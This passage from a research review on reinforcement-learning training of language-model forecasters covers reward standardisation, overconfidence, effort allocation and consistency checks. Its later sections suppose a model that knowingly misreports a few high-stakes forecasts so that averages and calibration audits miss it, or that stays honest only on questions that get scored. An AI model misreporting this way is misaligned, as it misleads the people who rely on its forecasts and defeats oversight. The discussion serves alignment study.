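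The two gains don't add up to the full improvement. In the swap experiment, AlphaBet with its own articles scored 0.074 better than the untrained model with its own articles. In the main test, where each model did its own research, the difference was 0.105. One reason may be that Ye and colleagues gave unusable forecasts the worst possible score in the main test, but in the swap experiment treated them as if they gave every outcome the same probability.

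Two examples from OpenForecaster's training show the difference between stating a better probability and finding a better answer. One question asked which country would face a new 25% US tariff by 30 July 2025. Before training, the model answered South Korea with a probability of 85%. Late in training, its answer was still wrong (the correct country was India), but it gave that answer a probability of only 30%, which cut its loss from 0.72 to 0.09. Another question asked who would give Harvard a week to produce records about its exchange visitors. The model first answered with the Secretary of Homeland Security, who appeared in the articles. Later, it used the reference to the Secretary of State in the question's background and correctly answered Marco Rubio.

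AlphaBet also improved on some of the harder forecasts. Ye and colleagues compared it with a version trained on only one date per event. Training on several dates improved the Brier score by 0.017 for forecasts made within three days of the event closing, but by 0.072 for those made more than two weeks ahead, when less evidence was available. So a reward that simply adds up Brier scores can produce large gains on hard forecasts. These may also be the forecasts where research improves the Brier score most.

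### Research that earned no reward

Ye and colleagues also retrained GLM-4.5-Air with OpenForecaster's method to compare the two approaches on the same model. During training, this version received up to five passages with each question and answered straight away. In the test, it could run its own searches but made only 8.3 tool calls per forecast, compared with 12.4 for the untrained model.

The drop in searching looks more like a side effect of learning to answer from whatever was in the prompt than a decision to save effort. The model couldn't search during training, so the reward couldn't directly encourage or discourage searching. Ye and colleagues don't say whether the model cut back more on hard questions than on easy ones.

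Ye and colleagues think the thinner evidence limited this model's improvement. Its Brier score was better than the untrained model's on FutureX, another forecasting benchmark (0.583 compared with 0.612), but worse on the main test (0.765 compared with 0.731). The worse result could also be due to the answer format. The model named one outcome and its probability, and the researchers spread the remaining probability evenly over all the other outcomes, however unlikely they were.

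In a second case, one version of AlphaBet kept a notebook that it could read when it returned to the same event at a later date. The reward for each date reinforced or discouraged everything the model wrote on that date, including its notes. Training also penalised notes that had the wrong structure or disagreed with the current forecast, but it did not reward notes for improving later forecasts.

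The version with the notebook did slightly worse than the version without it, scoring 0.630 compared with 0.626 on the main test and 0.545 compared with 0.528 on FutureX. These differences are small relative to the uncertainty in the scores. Ye and colleagues suggest a plausible reason the notes didn't help, which is that they earned no credit for later forecasts. If so, a more aggregate reward that counted later scores toward the reward for a note would encourage the model to put more effort into recording what it will need, but it would also make the training signal noisier.

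AlphaBet can't show how a model divides scarce effort among questions, because the reward didn't penalize searches and each forecast had its own limit of 200 tool calls.

### Reasoning length, difficulty and stakes

Studies outside forecasting give some idea of how models distribute effort. *mmPISA-bench* (2026) tested models in 43 languages with questions based on PISA, an international assessment of school students. Harder questions led to longer outputs, even though those questions were often shorter.

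When problems are nearly out of reach, models can use fewer tokens as difficulty increases. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) tested models on mathematics problems at four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4 Pro's failed attempts averaged 79,100 tokens at the easiest level and 54,800 at the hardest, while Claude Opus 4.6's averaged 101,700 and 73,900. The study's simplest explanation is that models abandon lines of reasoning sooner when a problem is very hard.

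Part of that drop comes from looking only at failures, since failed attempts on easy problems tend to be long. Across all attempts, DeepSeek's average fell only from 62,800 to 54,800 tokens, and another model, Kimi K2.6, used slightly more tokens at the hardest level than at the easiest. Giving up early isn't necessarily a mistake if more work is very unlikely to produce an answer.

Users can often set how much effort a model makes, but the setting may have little effect on which questions get that effort. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that raising the setting hardly changed the length of reasoning on arithmetic, and that its effect on other tasks was small compared with the differences between tasks. The researchers infer that the setting mostly acts as an upper limit, and that training determines how much of the allowed effort a model uses on each question. If so, a developer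 who wants a model to work harder on questions about rare events would have to change its training.

Unlike these studies, *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) separated a question's difficulty from its stakes, meaning how much the total reward depends on that question. Seven DeepSeek and Qwen models took mathematics exams with 5, 10 or 20 problems. Each model saw all the problems and their point values at once and had to earn as many points as possible within a single token limit for the whole exam. In one version, each problem was worth a random number of points from 1 to 15, regardless of its difficulty or position.

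The table shows how strongly the number of tokens used on a problem correlated with its points, difficulty and position in the exam. The last two rows come from a version in which every problem was worth the same number of points.

| Correlation of tokens spent with | 5 problems | 10 problems | 20 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points | 0.00 | +0.04 | +0.11 |
| Difficulty | +0.33 | +0.26 | +0.11 |
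| Place in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |

Models put more effort into harder problems, but hardly any more into valuable ones. In long exams, the effort a problem received depended mainly on whether it came early. The five smaller models seriously attempted 80% of the problems in the shortest exams and only 40% in the longest. In one set of ten-problem exams, a model on average used about a third of its tokens on problems it had failed to solve even when it worked on them separately with a large token allowance.

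Asking the models to plan their token use helped them reach more problems. In the longest exams, the five smaller models attempted 54% of the problems instead of 40%, but they still didn't favour the ones worth more points. Fan and colleagues also found that point values had almost no effect on effort in a test of predicting the output of short programs.

If forecasting models behave the same way, they will probably put little effort into the last few questions in a prompt of twenty, however important those questions are. Asking each question separately would avoid this.

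But the exams don't show what a forecasting reward teaches, because Fan and colleagues told the models what each problem was worth and didn't train them on those points. A forecasting model learns about stakes through training instead of from a prompt. Research on a 2% event earns little under the Brier score, so training reinforces that research less. A model could therefore ignore stated points and still have learned to neglect rare events.

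A limited search found no study that varies the stakes of forecasting questions while keeping their difficulty fixed. A developer could run one by choosing two topics of similar difficulty, such as elections and court cases, and multiplying the reward for one of them by ten during training. The reward would also have to include a small penalty for each search. Without that penalty, finding no difference between the topics would be weak evidence about what the model does when searching lowers its reward. If the model searched more on the topic with the larger reward, and a second run with the weights reversed moved the extra searching to the other topic, the stakes would be the likely cause.

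## Overconfidence produced by the training algorithm

A strictly proper reward doesn't guarantee that a trained model will report honestly, because the training algorithm may rescale the scores before using them. Standard GRPO does this through reward standardisation, which tends to push forecasts of likely events toward 100% and forecasts of unlikely events toward 0%. The distortion comes from how the algorithm compares the model's attempts at the same question, so it doesn't require a rival, as it would in a contest for first place.

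### Dividing by the spread

An attempt's *advantage* is the number that determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it. Suppose attempt $i$ earns the reward $R_i$, and the attempts have an average reward of $\bar R$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The advantage without standardisation is

$$A_i = R_i - \bar R,$$

and with standardisation it is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma + \epsilon},$$

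where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Subtracting the average reward is harmless because it takes the same amount from every attempt's reward. Ye and colleagues prove that it makes the average adjustment smaller (by a quarter if there are four attempts) without changing its direction. Dividing by the spread of the rewards is a problem because the spread depends on whether the event happened.

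The four attempts from the first section reported 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 for an event with a 70% chance. Their Brier rewards have a standard deviation of 0.088 if the event happens and 0.210 if it doesn't, so standardisation magnifies the advantages more than twice as much when the event happens.

| Report | Average advantage without standardisation | Average advantage with standardisation |
|---|---|---|
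| 0.5 | −0.0175 | −0.645 |
| 0.6 | +0.0125 | −0.089 |
| 0.7 | +0.0225 | +0.279 |
| 0.9 | −0.0175 | +0.455 |

With standardisation, training favours a report of 0.9 most, instead of the honest report of 0.7. Standardisation reduces the ratio of what a report of 0.9 loses when wrong to what it gains when right from 2.8 to 1.2.

### Why the pull continues past the honest report

Ye and colleagues also work out which report standardised training favours. Let $h$ be the probability that the model's evidence supports, and let $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$ be the spreads of the scores if the event happens and if it doesn't. With many attempts at each question, training pulls the reports toward

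$$t = \frac{h/\sigma_1}{h/\sigma_1 + (1-h)/\sigma_0}$$

instead of $h$. An organiser who gives a question more weight after a flood than after a dry year creates the same kind of distortion. Here the weights are $1/\sigma_1$ and $1/\sigma_0$, and the algorithm sets them without anyone choosing them.

Suppose the evidence supports 0.7 and the attempts cluster tightly around 0.7. Raising a report by one percentage point improves its Brier reward by about 0.006 if the event happens and worsens it by about 0.014 if it doesn't. The two spreads are therefore in the ratio 0.3 to 0.7, and the target is

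$$t = \frac{0.7/0.3}{0.7/0.3 + 0.3/0.7} \approx 0.845.$$

Once the attempts cluster around 0.845, training pulls them toward a target of about 0.93, and once they cluster there, it pulls them toward about 0.97. Each step multiplies the odds by 7/3, so the target stays above the reports as they approach certainty.

Changing the scoring rule doesn't prevent this overconfidence. If a forecaster believes 70%, a slight increase from 70% must leave the average score unchanged under a strictly proper rule. The increase raises the score 70% of the time and lowers it 30% of the time, so the loss has to be 7/3 as large as the gain. This is true of the log score, the Brier score and every other smooth strictly proper rule. When the attempts are close together, standardisation makes the loss and the gain equal, so raising the report always increases the average reward.

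The reward for a tight cluster therefore acts like the improper rule in the first section, under which a forecaster's score is the probability it gave to the actual outcome. Higher reports score better on average when the evidence supports a probability above 50%, and lower reports score better when it supports one below 50%. At exactly 50%, the report doesn't affect the average reward. Training would therefore not, on average, correct a model that says 80% for every coin toss, whereas the ordinary Brier reward would push it toward 50%.

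With two attempts per question, the effect doesn't depend on how close together the attempts are. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that standardisation then keeps only the sign of the difference between the rewards. The attempt closer to the outcome gets +1 and the other gets −1, so for an event with a 70% chance, the higher report gets +1 in 70% of cases.

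With larger groups, standardisation can cause almost no distortion at first. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, simulated a model whose reports for an event with a 70% chance were distributed evenly from 1% to 99%. The rewards then varied about as much when the event happened as when it didn't, so standardisation did little harm. When the reports concentrated around 70%, standardisation began to favour higher reports, and the bias was stronger still when the reports were already far too high. A model could therefore improve early in training and become overconfident later.

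Ye and colleagues note that the distortion can also flatten forecasts. If the evidence supports 0.7 but the attempts cluster around 0.4, the formula gives a target of about 0.61. On a yes-or-no question, the flattening is temporary, because the target passes 0.7 once the reports rise above 0.5. On questions with more than two possible outcomes, standardisation can move probability between outcomes less predictably. Ye and colleagues prove that standardisation sharpens the forecast if the more likely outcomes have smaller spreads.

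The proof assumes that all attempts at a question have the same evidence. In AlphaBet, each attempt runs its own searches and finds different articles, so the formula only approximates that system.

### Tests with known probabilities and with genes

Bereket and Leskovec first tested the effect on artificial questions. They created 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories and gave each category its own chance of Yes, drawn at random between 0% and 100%. In place of a language model, they used a table of how often to give each answer from 1% to 99% in each category, and trained it with the log score.

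By the end of training under standard GRPO, the model predicted 99% for every category with a chance above 50% and 1% for every category below. Its ECE was 0.239, about what one would expect, since the chances in the upper half average around 75%, 24 points below 99%. Without standardisation, the ECE was 0.002.

They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on a real biology problem. The model estimated the chance that turning down a gene would strongly affect a given pattern of activity in human cells. The outcomes came from laboratory experiments, and the test used genes that the model hadn't seen in training. The table also includes two algorithms that don't divide by the spread. RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other attempts, and PPO subtracts a learned estimate of the reward.

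| Algorithm | ECE, artificial questions | Accuracy, artificial questions | ECE, genes | Accuracy, genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 0.239 | 75% | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without standardisation | 0.002 | 75% | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 75% | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 75% | 0.038 | 67% |

Accuracy here is how often the forecast was on the right side of 50%. Standardisation hardly changes accuracy because it pushes forecasts away from 50% but seldom across it. A developer who tracked only accuracy would therefore miss the overconfidence.

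The overconfident forecasts also contain less information. On the artificial questions, a category with a 55% chance and one with a 95% chance both got forecasts of 99%, so nobody could recover the difference by correcting the forecasts afterwards. Bereket and Leskovec measured how often a question that resolved Yes had a higher forecast than one that resolved No, counting ties as half. The figure was 82% without standardisation and 75% with it. The drop on the gene questions was smaller, from 72% to 69%, which left much of the model's ranking intact.

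The gene comparison is somewhat unfair to standard GRPO. Bereket and Leskovec picked the best checkpoint for each of the other algorithms, but used the standard GRPO model from the same point in training, although its validation score had started falling much earlier. They wanted to see what continued training would do. A developer who stopped standard GRPO training early might have got a better calibrated model.

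Another possible cause of the overconfidence was clipping, which limits how much one round of training can change the model. In the artificial test, Bereket and Leskovec got almost the same results when they varied the clipping limit or removed clipping.

### Tests with real events

Turtel and colleagues saw the same problem with news events in their 2025 experiment. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on questions from Polymarket, using the negative Brier score and four attempts per question. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of its forecasts were at most 10% or at least 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without standardisation, only 7.9% were in those ranges.

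Some of the extreme reports didn't match the model's own reasoning. When asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press conference, the model described the chance as "extremely low, almost zero" and then reported 0.000. On another question, it wrote "unless I'm missing something, the probability is 1". Both reports left out the doubt expressed in the reasoning, a reporting problem that more research wouldn't fix.

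Removing standardisation caused a different problem, with some answers switching between English and Chinese mid-sentence and others containing gibberish. Turtel and colleagues then added guard-rails, including penalties for gibberish, text in other languages and answers without an explanation. They trained with these guard-rails on a larger dataset, which included about 100,000 extra automatically generated questions. After this training, 13.1% of forecasts were in the extreme ranges and gibberish was less common. The paper doesn't specify which algorithm produced the 13.1%, and the dataset also changed, so the figure doesn't isolate the guard-rails' effect on overconfidence.

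An extreme forecast is sometimes right, so the share of extreme forecasts doesn't measure overconfidence directly. Turtel and colleagues also reported accuracy and calibration on their test questions. Their best forecaster combined seven runs trained with ReMax, an algorithm that subtracts a baseline but doesn't divide by the spread.

| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
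| GRPO without standardisation, larger dataset | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| ReMax, seven runs combined, larger dataset | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Both trained forecasters were better calibrated than o1, although o1 was probably a far larger model. The ReMax forecaster's lead in accuracy was statistically significant, but the GRPO model's slightly smaller lead wasn't.

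Ye and colleagues ran the best-controlled test on real events. They trained GLM-4.5-Air four times, using either the Brier or the log score as the reward, each with and without standardisation. The two runs with the same reward used the same data, search tools and other settings. The table shows the results after 39 training steps, on 3,188 forecasts per model. Brier scores are on the 0-to-2 scale.

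| Training reward | Standardisation | Average Brier score | Average log score | Unusable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | Yes | 0.763 | −2.005 | 121 |
| Brier | No | 0.673 | −1.515 | 3 |
| Log | Yes | 0.779 | −2.127 | 10 |
| Log | No | 0.687 | −1.542 | 13 |

Standardisation worsened both scores under both rewards, and the damage grew during training. On forecasts that both models in a pair answered properly, the share with the right top choice didn't differ significantly. Most of the damage was to calibration, and the standardised models were more confident, as the theory predicts.

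Unusable answers account for about half of the Brier gap in the first pair, because each received the worst possible score, 2. Without them, the two averages are about 0.71 and 0.67. The second pair has few unusable answers and still has a gap of about 0.09. The untrained model scored 0.731 on the same events, so training with the log score and standardisation made its forecasts worse.

The log reward itself also slightly encouraged overconfidence, because Ye and colleagues kept it finite by treating any probability below 0.1% as 0.1%. If the event happens, a forecast of zero then earns the same reward as a forecast of 0.1%, so a model maximizes its expected reward by reporting zero whenever it believes the chance is below about 0.27%. Both models in the pair had this incentive, so it doesn't explain the difference between them.

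### How standardisation reweights questions

Standardisation also changes how much each question counts. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, using mathematics problems whose answers are either right or wrong. If a model solves one problem in half of its attempts and another in one attempt out of 16, the spreads are 0.5 and 0.24. Dividing by them doubles the weight of the harder problem relative to the other. An easy problem that the model fails once in 16 attempts gains just as much. Liu and colleagues call this a difficulty bias, and their version of the algorithm, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), leaves out the division.

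*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) describes the spread as a measure of how much the attempts disagree. Standard GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO doesn't, and DAPO discards questions where the spread is zero.

Forecasting questions with the least disagreement are often about rare events. Suppose a model's reports typically vary by 10 percentage points on an even-odds question and by one point on an event with a 2% chance. If neither event happens, the Brier rewards vary by about 0.1 on the even-odds question and 0.0004 on the 2% question. The advantages on the even-odds question are therefore about 250 times as large without standardisation, but about the same size with it.

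This cancels any weights the developer has set. If he multiplies the reward for an important question by 56, as in the section on effort, the spread also grows 56-fold, so the advantages stay the same. A weight still matters if it applies to only part of the reward, for example to make accuracy count for more relative to a penalty on searches.

Standardisation could reduce the neglect of rare events. In the earlier example, research on an event with a 2% chance either lowers the forecast to zero or raises it to 10%. Suppose half of the attempts do the research and reach the same forecast, and the rest report 2%. After standardisation, each researched attempt gets +1 if research improved its score and −1 if research worsened it, however large the difference. Research helps 82% of the time, so its average advantage is +0.64, compared with +0.60 on the even-odds question. The average would reach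 twice its standard error after about six rare-event questions, compared with about 730 under the plain Brier reward.

But standardisation also rewards reporting 0% without doing any research. If half of the attempts do this and the other half report 2%, the reports of 0% score better 98% of the time. Their average advantage is +0.96, which is higher than the advantage from doing the research. The plain Brier reward would slightly discourage reports of 0%, because they lose more in the 2% of cases in which the event happens than they gain in all the others.

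Liu and colleagues point out another bias in standard GRPO, which divides each attempt's contribution by the attempt's length. If two attempts give the same bad forecast, one in 500 tokens and the other in 5,000, training discourages each token of the longer one only a tenth as much. A model can therefore learn to write longer bad answers, so longer reasoning doesn't necessarily mean that a forecaster is putting more useful work into the question. Dr. GRPO also removes the division by length.

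Work outside forecasting also suggests leaving out standardisation when rewards are noisy. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that leaving it out improved results when a learned model graded the answers on a fine scale, but made little difference when rewards were sparse and free of noise. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026), a model trained without standardisation scored 0.06 higher, on average, on a measure of whether its stated confidence matched its own uncertainty.

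Developers originally standardised to keep the size of the updates steady. They could get much of the same benefit by dividing by the spread across a whole batch of questions, which Liu and colleagues describe as the more usual practice in reinforcement learning. Every question in the batch then has the same divisor, and one event's outcome barely affects it.

### What recent forecasting projects do

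Most forecasting projects that specify their method now leave out standardisation. AlphaBet, OpenForecaster and a 2026 experiment by Turtel and colleagues all omit it. *Sample What You Say* (2026), which trains models to give random answers in the proportions they state, also omits it.

*Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, published by Thinking Machines in March 2026, describes how the forecasting company Mantic trained GPT-OSS-120B on about 10,000 questions. Mantic used the Brier reward, with eight attempts per question and no standardisation. On questions from a Metaculus tournament, the model's average score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly ahead of the best general-purpose models in the comparison. The score is a rescaled log score, with 0 for always answering 50% and 100 for perfect foresight.

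Mantic doesn't report calibration or the share of extreme forecasts, but its model's score is some evidence against severe overconfidence. A forecast of 99% earns about 99 points if it is right and loses 564 if it is wrong, so a model that often said 99% without good reason would have scored badly. Mantic's model also describes when the event might happen as a mixture of scenarios, and software uses this to calculate the probability that it happens before the deadline. Because the model doesn't state that probability directly, it may be less likely to carelessly report 0% or 100%.

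Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, a worked example for developers, doesn't specify whether it standardises rewards. It trains on 1,024 questions twice, with 32 attempts at each. For Qwen3.8-27B, one minus the Brier score rose from 0.800 to 0.829 on later events, and the share of forecasts on the right side of 50% rose from 72.9% to 75.3%. For GLM-5.3, the same figures rose from 0.795 to 0.848 and from 72.5% to 78.3%. Growing overconfidence would normally worsen the Brier score and leave accuracy about the same, but both measures improved for both models.

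*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is harder to interpret. It trained three small open-weight models on events due to resolve the next day, using GRPO with the negative Brier score as the reward and four attempts per question. It cites the original version of GRPO and mentions no change to the standardisation step. If the training kept that step, the theory predicts that forecasts would drift toward the extremes, yet both the Brier score and the ECE improved over eight days of training.

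The training may have been too short for the drift to appear. Each day had 500 questions, and about a third had no answer available in time, so each model learned from roughly 2,600 questions in all. The models may also have started with widely scattered reports, which standardisation distorts less. They could also find prediction-market prices through web searches, so learning to copy those prices would have improved their calibration whatever the algorithm did. A comparison of training with and without standardisation, like the one for AlphaBet, would show whether the step did any harm.

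None of these projects reports that forecasts drifted toward the middle of the probability range, but most of them don't publish enough to rule it out. ECE alone can't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. If a model gives each of a set of events a 90% probability, the gap is 10 points whether 80% or 100% of them happen. Developers could settle this by publishing how often events happened at each level of reported probability.

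Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, warn that a model trained on outcomes may also end up forecasting near 0% or 100% after enough passes through the same questions. They suggest stopping training early. Memorising outcomes on repeated passes is a separate problem from the distortion caused by standardisation, so a developer would need to address both, for example by using each question once and removing standardisation.

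Rewarding a model for matching market prices avoids the distortion, even when the rewards are standardised. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2026) trained small models on 512 Polymarket questions and scored each report against the market price instead of the outcome. The price was already known, so each set of attempts had only one possible spread of rewards, and dividing by it couldn't favour one outcome over the other. A model with 1.5 billion parameters came closer to the market prices than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

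Levy concluded that market prices work better as a reward than outcomes because outcomes are so noisy. In one experiment, Levy took mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75, treated each answer as the percentage chance of a Yes, and rewarded the model according to a Yes or No drawn at random with that chance. One of the two runs learned almost as well as a model rewarded for the true answer, and the other learned little more than the answer format. Standardisation may be part of the reason, since Levy's GRPO formula includes it and it would have pushed the answers toward 0 or 100. However, Lee and colleagues point out that a model trained only on market prices will find it hard to forecast better than the market.

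## Rare, unresolved and linked questions

Even without the distortion from standardisation, a good average is weak evidence about any single answer. Suppose a forecaster answers 10,000 questions and is honest on all but ten, where it believes the event is 90% likely but reports 2%. Each misreport adds $(0.9-0.02)^2 \approx 0.77$ to its expected Brier score on that question. Together they add about 7.7 to the total, which raises the average by only 0.0008.

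Chance alone moves the average by more than that. If all the other forecasts are honest reports of 70%, the average has a standard error of about 0.0018. The log score penalises each misreport by 3.2 points, but the ten misreports also move the average log score by less than one standard error. Asking more questions makes the ten harder to detect, because the noise in the total grows while they still add only 7.7 points.

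The misreports also barely show up in calibration figures. Suppose the forecaster honestly reports 2% on 1,000 other questions, and 20 of those events happen. About nine of the ten misreported events happen too, which raises the rate for the whole group from 2% to 2.9% and the ECE by less than 0.001. An auditor who looked for the worst individual scores would find those nine mixed in with 20 honest forecasts that had exactly the same score.

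Sorting the questions by topic could expose the ten misreports. If they all concern one company and the auditor thinks to check it, the auditor will see that about nine of the ten events forecast at 2% happened. If the events were independent and the forecasts accurate, the chance of that would be less than one in a hundred trillion.

Training detects such misreports better than evaluation does. GRPO compares a model's attempts at the same question, so the other 9,990 questions don't dilute the comparison. If some attempts report 90% and others 2%, the 90% reports score 0.95 better when the event happens and 0.81 worse when it doesn't. The average advantage reaches twice its standard error after about two such questions, compared with 28 questions when the advantage comes from researching an even-odds question. This works only if the event resolves and the attempts differ. If all eight attempts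 report exactly 2%, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question.

### When one answer can do great harm

Whether ten bad answers matter depends on how people use them. In *Low stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, calls a setting low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, so only average behaviour over a long period matters. That period has to be much longer than the time it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. He separates this from handling catastrophes, where a few decisions can do damage before the system can be retrained.

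Christiano's formal goal for the low-stakes case is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that always serves its users well, within a constant multiple of

$$\rho k\sqrt{T}.$$

Here $T$ is the number of decisions, $\rho$ is the most that one decision can cost, and $k$ is how many decisions pass before the system can learn from an earlier one. With 10,000 forecasts, immediate feedback ($k=1$) and a constant of 1, the allowance is $100\rho$. A forecaster can therefore make ten of the worst possible errors, which cost at most $10\rho$, and still meet the goal. That may be acceptable if each error costs at most $1,000, but if one error could cost $10 million, the allowance would be $1 billion.

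The Brier score doesn't distinguish these cases. The city can spend $5 million to avoid $100 million of flood damage. If the forecaster believes a flood is 90% likely but reports 2%, the city takes no precaution, which raises its expected loss by $85 million. The misreport raises the forecaster's expected penalty by 0.77 points, the same as it would for a football match. Even a small misreport can be expensive if it crosses the city's 5% threshold. Reporting 4% instead of 6% raises the forecaster's expected penalty by 0.0004 points and costs the city an average of $1 million. Importance weights can raise the penalty, but only on questions that the organiser knows in advance to be important.

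Slow feedback also increases the allowance. If a model answers 1,000 questions a year about events ten years away, it gives 10,000 answers before it can learn from the first. The allowance is then 10,000 times what it would be with immediate feedback, even if no single answer can do much harm.

### Questions that never produce a score

Some questions never resolve. Metaculus annuls some, and a question about the effects of a policy has no outcome if nobody adopts the policy. A person who knows that nobody will score her answer gains nothing from honesty. If there is a chance $s$ that her answer will be scored, and $s$ depends on neither her report nor the outcome, reporting $r$ when she believes $b$ worsens her expected score by $s(r-b)^2$. Honesty is still best, but the incentive is weaker than if her answer were certain to be scored.

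In practice, a question's chance of being scored often depends on its outcome. Paleka and colleagues cite a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. It could only resolve No by 2025, because she would have turned 100 in 2026. A question about whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036 can resolve early only as Yes. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known dataset had resolved early.

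Suppose each event of a certain kind has a 20% chance of happening before its deadline, but a training set includes only questions about events that have already happened. Under any strictly proper scoring rule, a model then gets the best expected score by reporting 100% on every one of these questions. Paleka and colleagues recommend including a question only if researchers could have confirmed its answer by now, whatever that answer turned out to be.

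On questions that never enter training, the reward doesn't favour any answer, so the model's reports depend on how its habits generalise. Christiano regards generalising from questions people can evaluate to ones they can't as a core part of the alignment problem. A model could learn to report what its evidence supports on every question, or only on the kinds of question that are scored, and it would earn the same reward in training either way.

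Some evidence suggests that calibration gains from forecasting carry over to other kinds of questions. Chandak and colleagues found that training on forecasts also improved OpenForecaster's calibration on three benchmarks it had not trained on: SimpleQA (short factual questions), GPQA-Diamond (advanced science) and MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects). But these questions all have known answers, and calibration isn't the same as honesty, so the result doesn't settle how the model treats a question about 2040.

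### Checking forecasts against one another

Researchers can test forecasts without knowing the outcomes by looking for contradictions. If a model gives an event a 60% chance of happening and a 55% chance of not happening, at least one of the numbers is wrong.

Chandak and colleagues applied ten such checks to questions about events up to 2028. They measured contradictions in two ways: an arbitrage measure, based on how much a bettor could be certain of winning from them, and a frequentist measure, which compares them with what random noise would produce. In the main text of their paper, they report that training improved consistency by 44% on the arbitrage measure and 19% on the frequentist measure, but the detailed results in the appendix show average improvements of only 15% and 4%. The appendix figures are safer to use because they are broken down by check.

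| Check | Change in arbitrage violations | Change in frequentist violations |
|---|---|---|
| The chance of two events together fits the chance of each | −75% | −42% |
| An event is at least as likely as anything that implies it | −67% | −39% |
| Rewording the question doesn't change the answer | −33% | −17% |
| The chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100% | +46% | +37% |
| Average over all ten checks | −15% | −4% |

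Training made the model worse at one of the simplest checks, which is whether its probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to 100%. This is possibly because it had little practice in giving probabilities for yes-or-no questions. About 96% of its training questions asked it to name an answer and say how likely that answer was.

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) use a check that covers every logical relationship within a set of questions. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens. A theorem by Bruno de Finetti implies that a bettor can construct one against a set of probabilities exactly when the probabilities are incoherent, meaning they contradict one another.

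Andrews and Sarkar measure incoherence by the largest profit a bettor could guarantee per dollar of bets. In one of their examples, a model gave a stock a 40.00% chance of a small fall the next day, a 38.33% chance of a small rise, and an 81.67% chance of one or the other, though the two parts add up to only 78.33%. If tickets are priced at the model's probabilities and pay a dollar when the event happens, a bettor who buys a third of a ticket on each part and sells a third of a ticket on the combination makes 1.1 cents whatever the stock does. This measure also equals the smallest adjustment that would make the forecasts consistent. Here, moving each of the three probabilities by 1.1 percentage points is enough.

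One study tested 15 models on 100 stock-date pairs, asking 14 related questions about each pair in separate sessions. Average incoherence ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, although the more coherent models also tended to be more accurate. Irrelevant remarks in the prompt could raise GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence about tenfold. The largest increases came when the user offered an uninformed guess of 70% or mentioned feeling optimistic.

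Andrews and Sarkar also asked about a stock's return on a single day two, five or ten years ahead. Average incoherence was between 0.007 and 0.008, three to four times the figure for next-day returns. That is a reason to be careful with forecasts that nobody can score for years, though the distance in time may not be the whole cause, because the long-range prompts also included an instruction to assume that the company would survive.

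When one prompt contained all 14 next-day questions, GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence almost disappeared. The model can therefore produce probabilities that fit together, but often doesn't when it answers each question separately.

A coherent forecaster needn't be accurate or honest. Someone who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is coherent. A forecaster who believes a flood is 90% likely but reports 2% is also coherent, as long as it reports 98% for no flood and adjusts every related forecast to match. Contradictory reports can still be honest if the forecaster's beliefs contradict each other.

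Andrews and Sarkar suggest training models to be coherent by rewarding a whole set of answers based on the guaranteed profit a bettor could make from them. On its own, this reward would be as high for a model that arbitrarily gave one outcome a 100% chance as for a well-informed model. Combined with scores for the questions that do resolve, it could also constrain forecasts on the others. If a model has learned to give an event a 30% chance of happening by 2027, coherence rules out a forecast below 30% for the same event by 2040, but allows any figure from 30% to 100%.

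### Reasoning that the score ignores

If a question will never resolve, readers may judge the forecast by its reasoning. Outcome-based training doesn't score that reasoning, so a bad argument earns the full reward if it leads to a good forecast. OpenForecaster scored 0.91 out of 1 for correctly naming Marco Rubio as the official who would demand records from Harvard, even though its explanation included the false claim that he was already Secretary of State in 2024.

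A model's explanation can also contradict its answer. Asked when New York City would certify the results of its 24 June 2025 primary, OpenForecaster wrote that certification typically takes two to six weeks, but answered 15 August, more than seven weeks after the vote. The correct date was 15 July. The model lost only 0.04 points because it had given its answer a probability of 20%.

*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) warns that a model's reasoning can be coherent without supporting its conclusion, and that this is particularly hard to detect in forecasting because nobody knows the outcome when the model answers. A persuasive explanation is therefore weak evidence for a forecast that nobody can check.

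### Forecasts that change what happens

The additivity argument also assumes that reports don't affect outcomes. Most work on scoring rules makes the same assumption, according to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), which cites an explicit statement of it from 1956.

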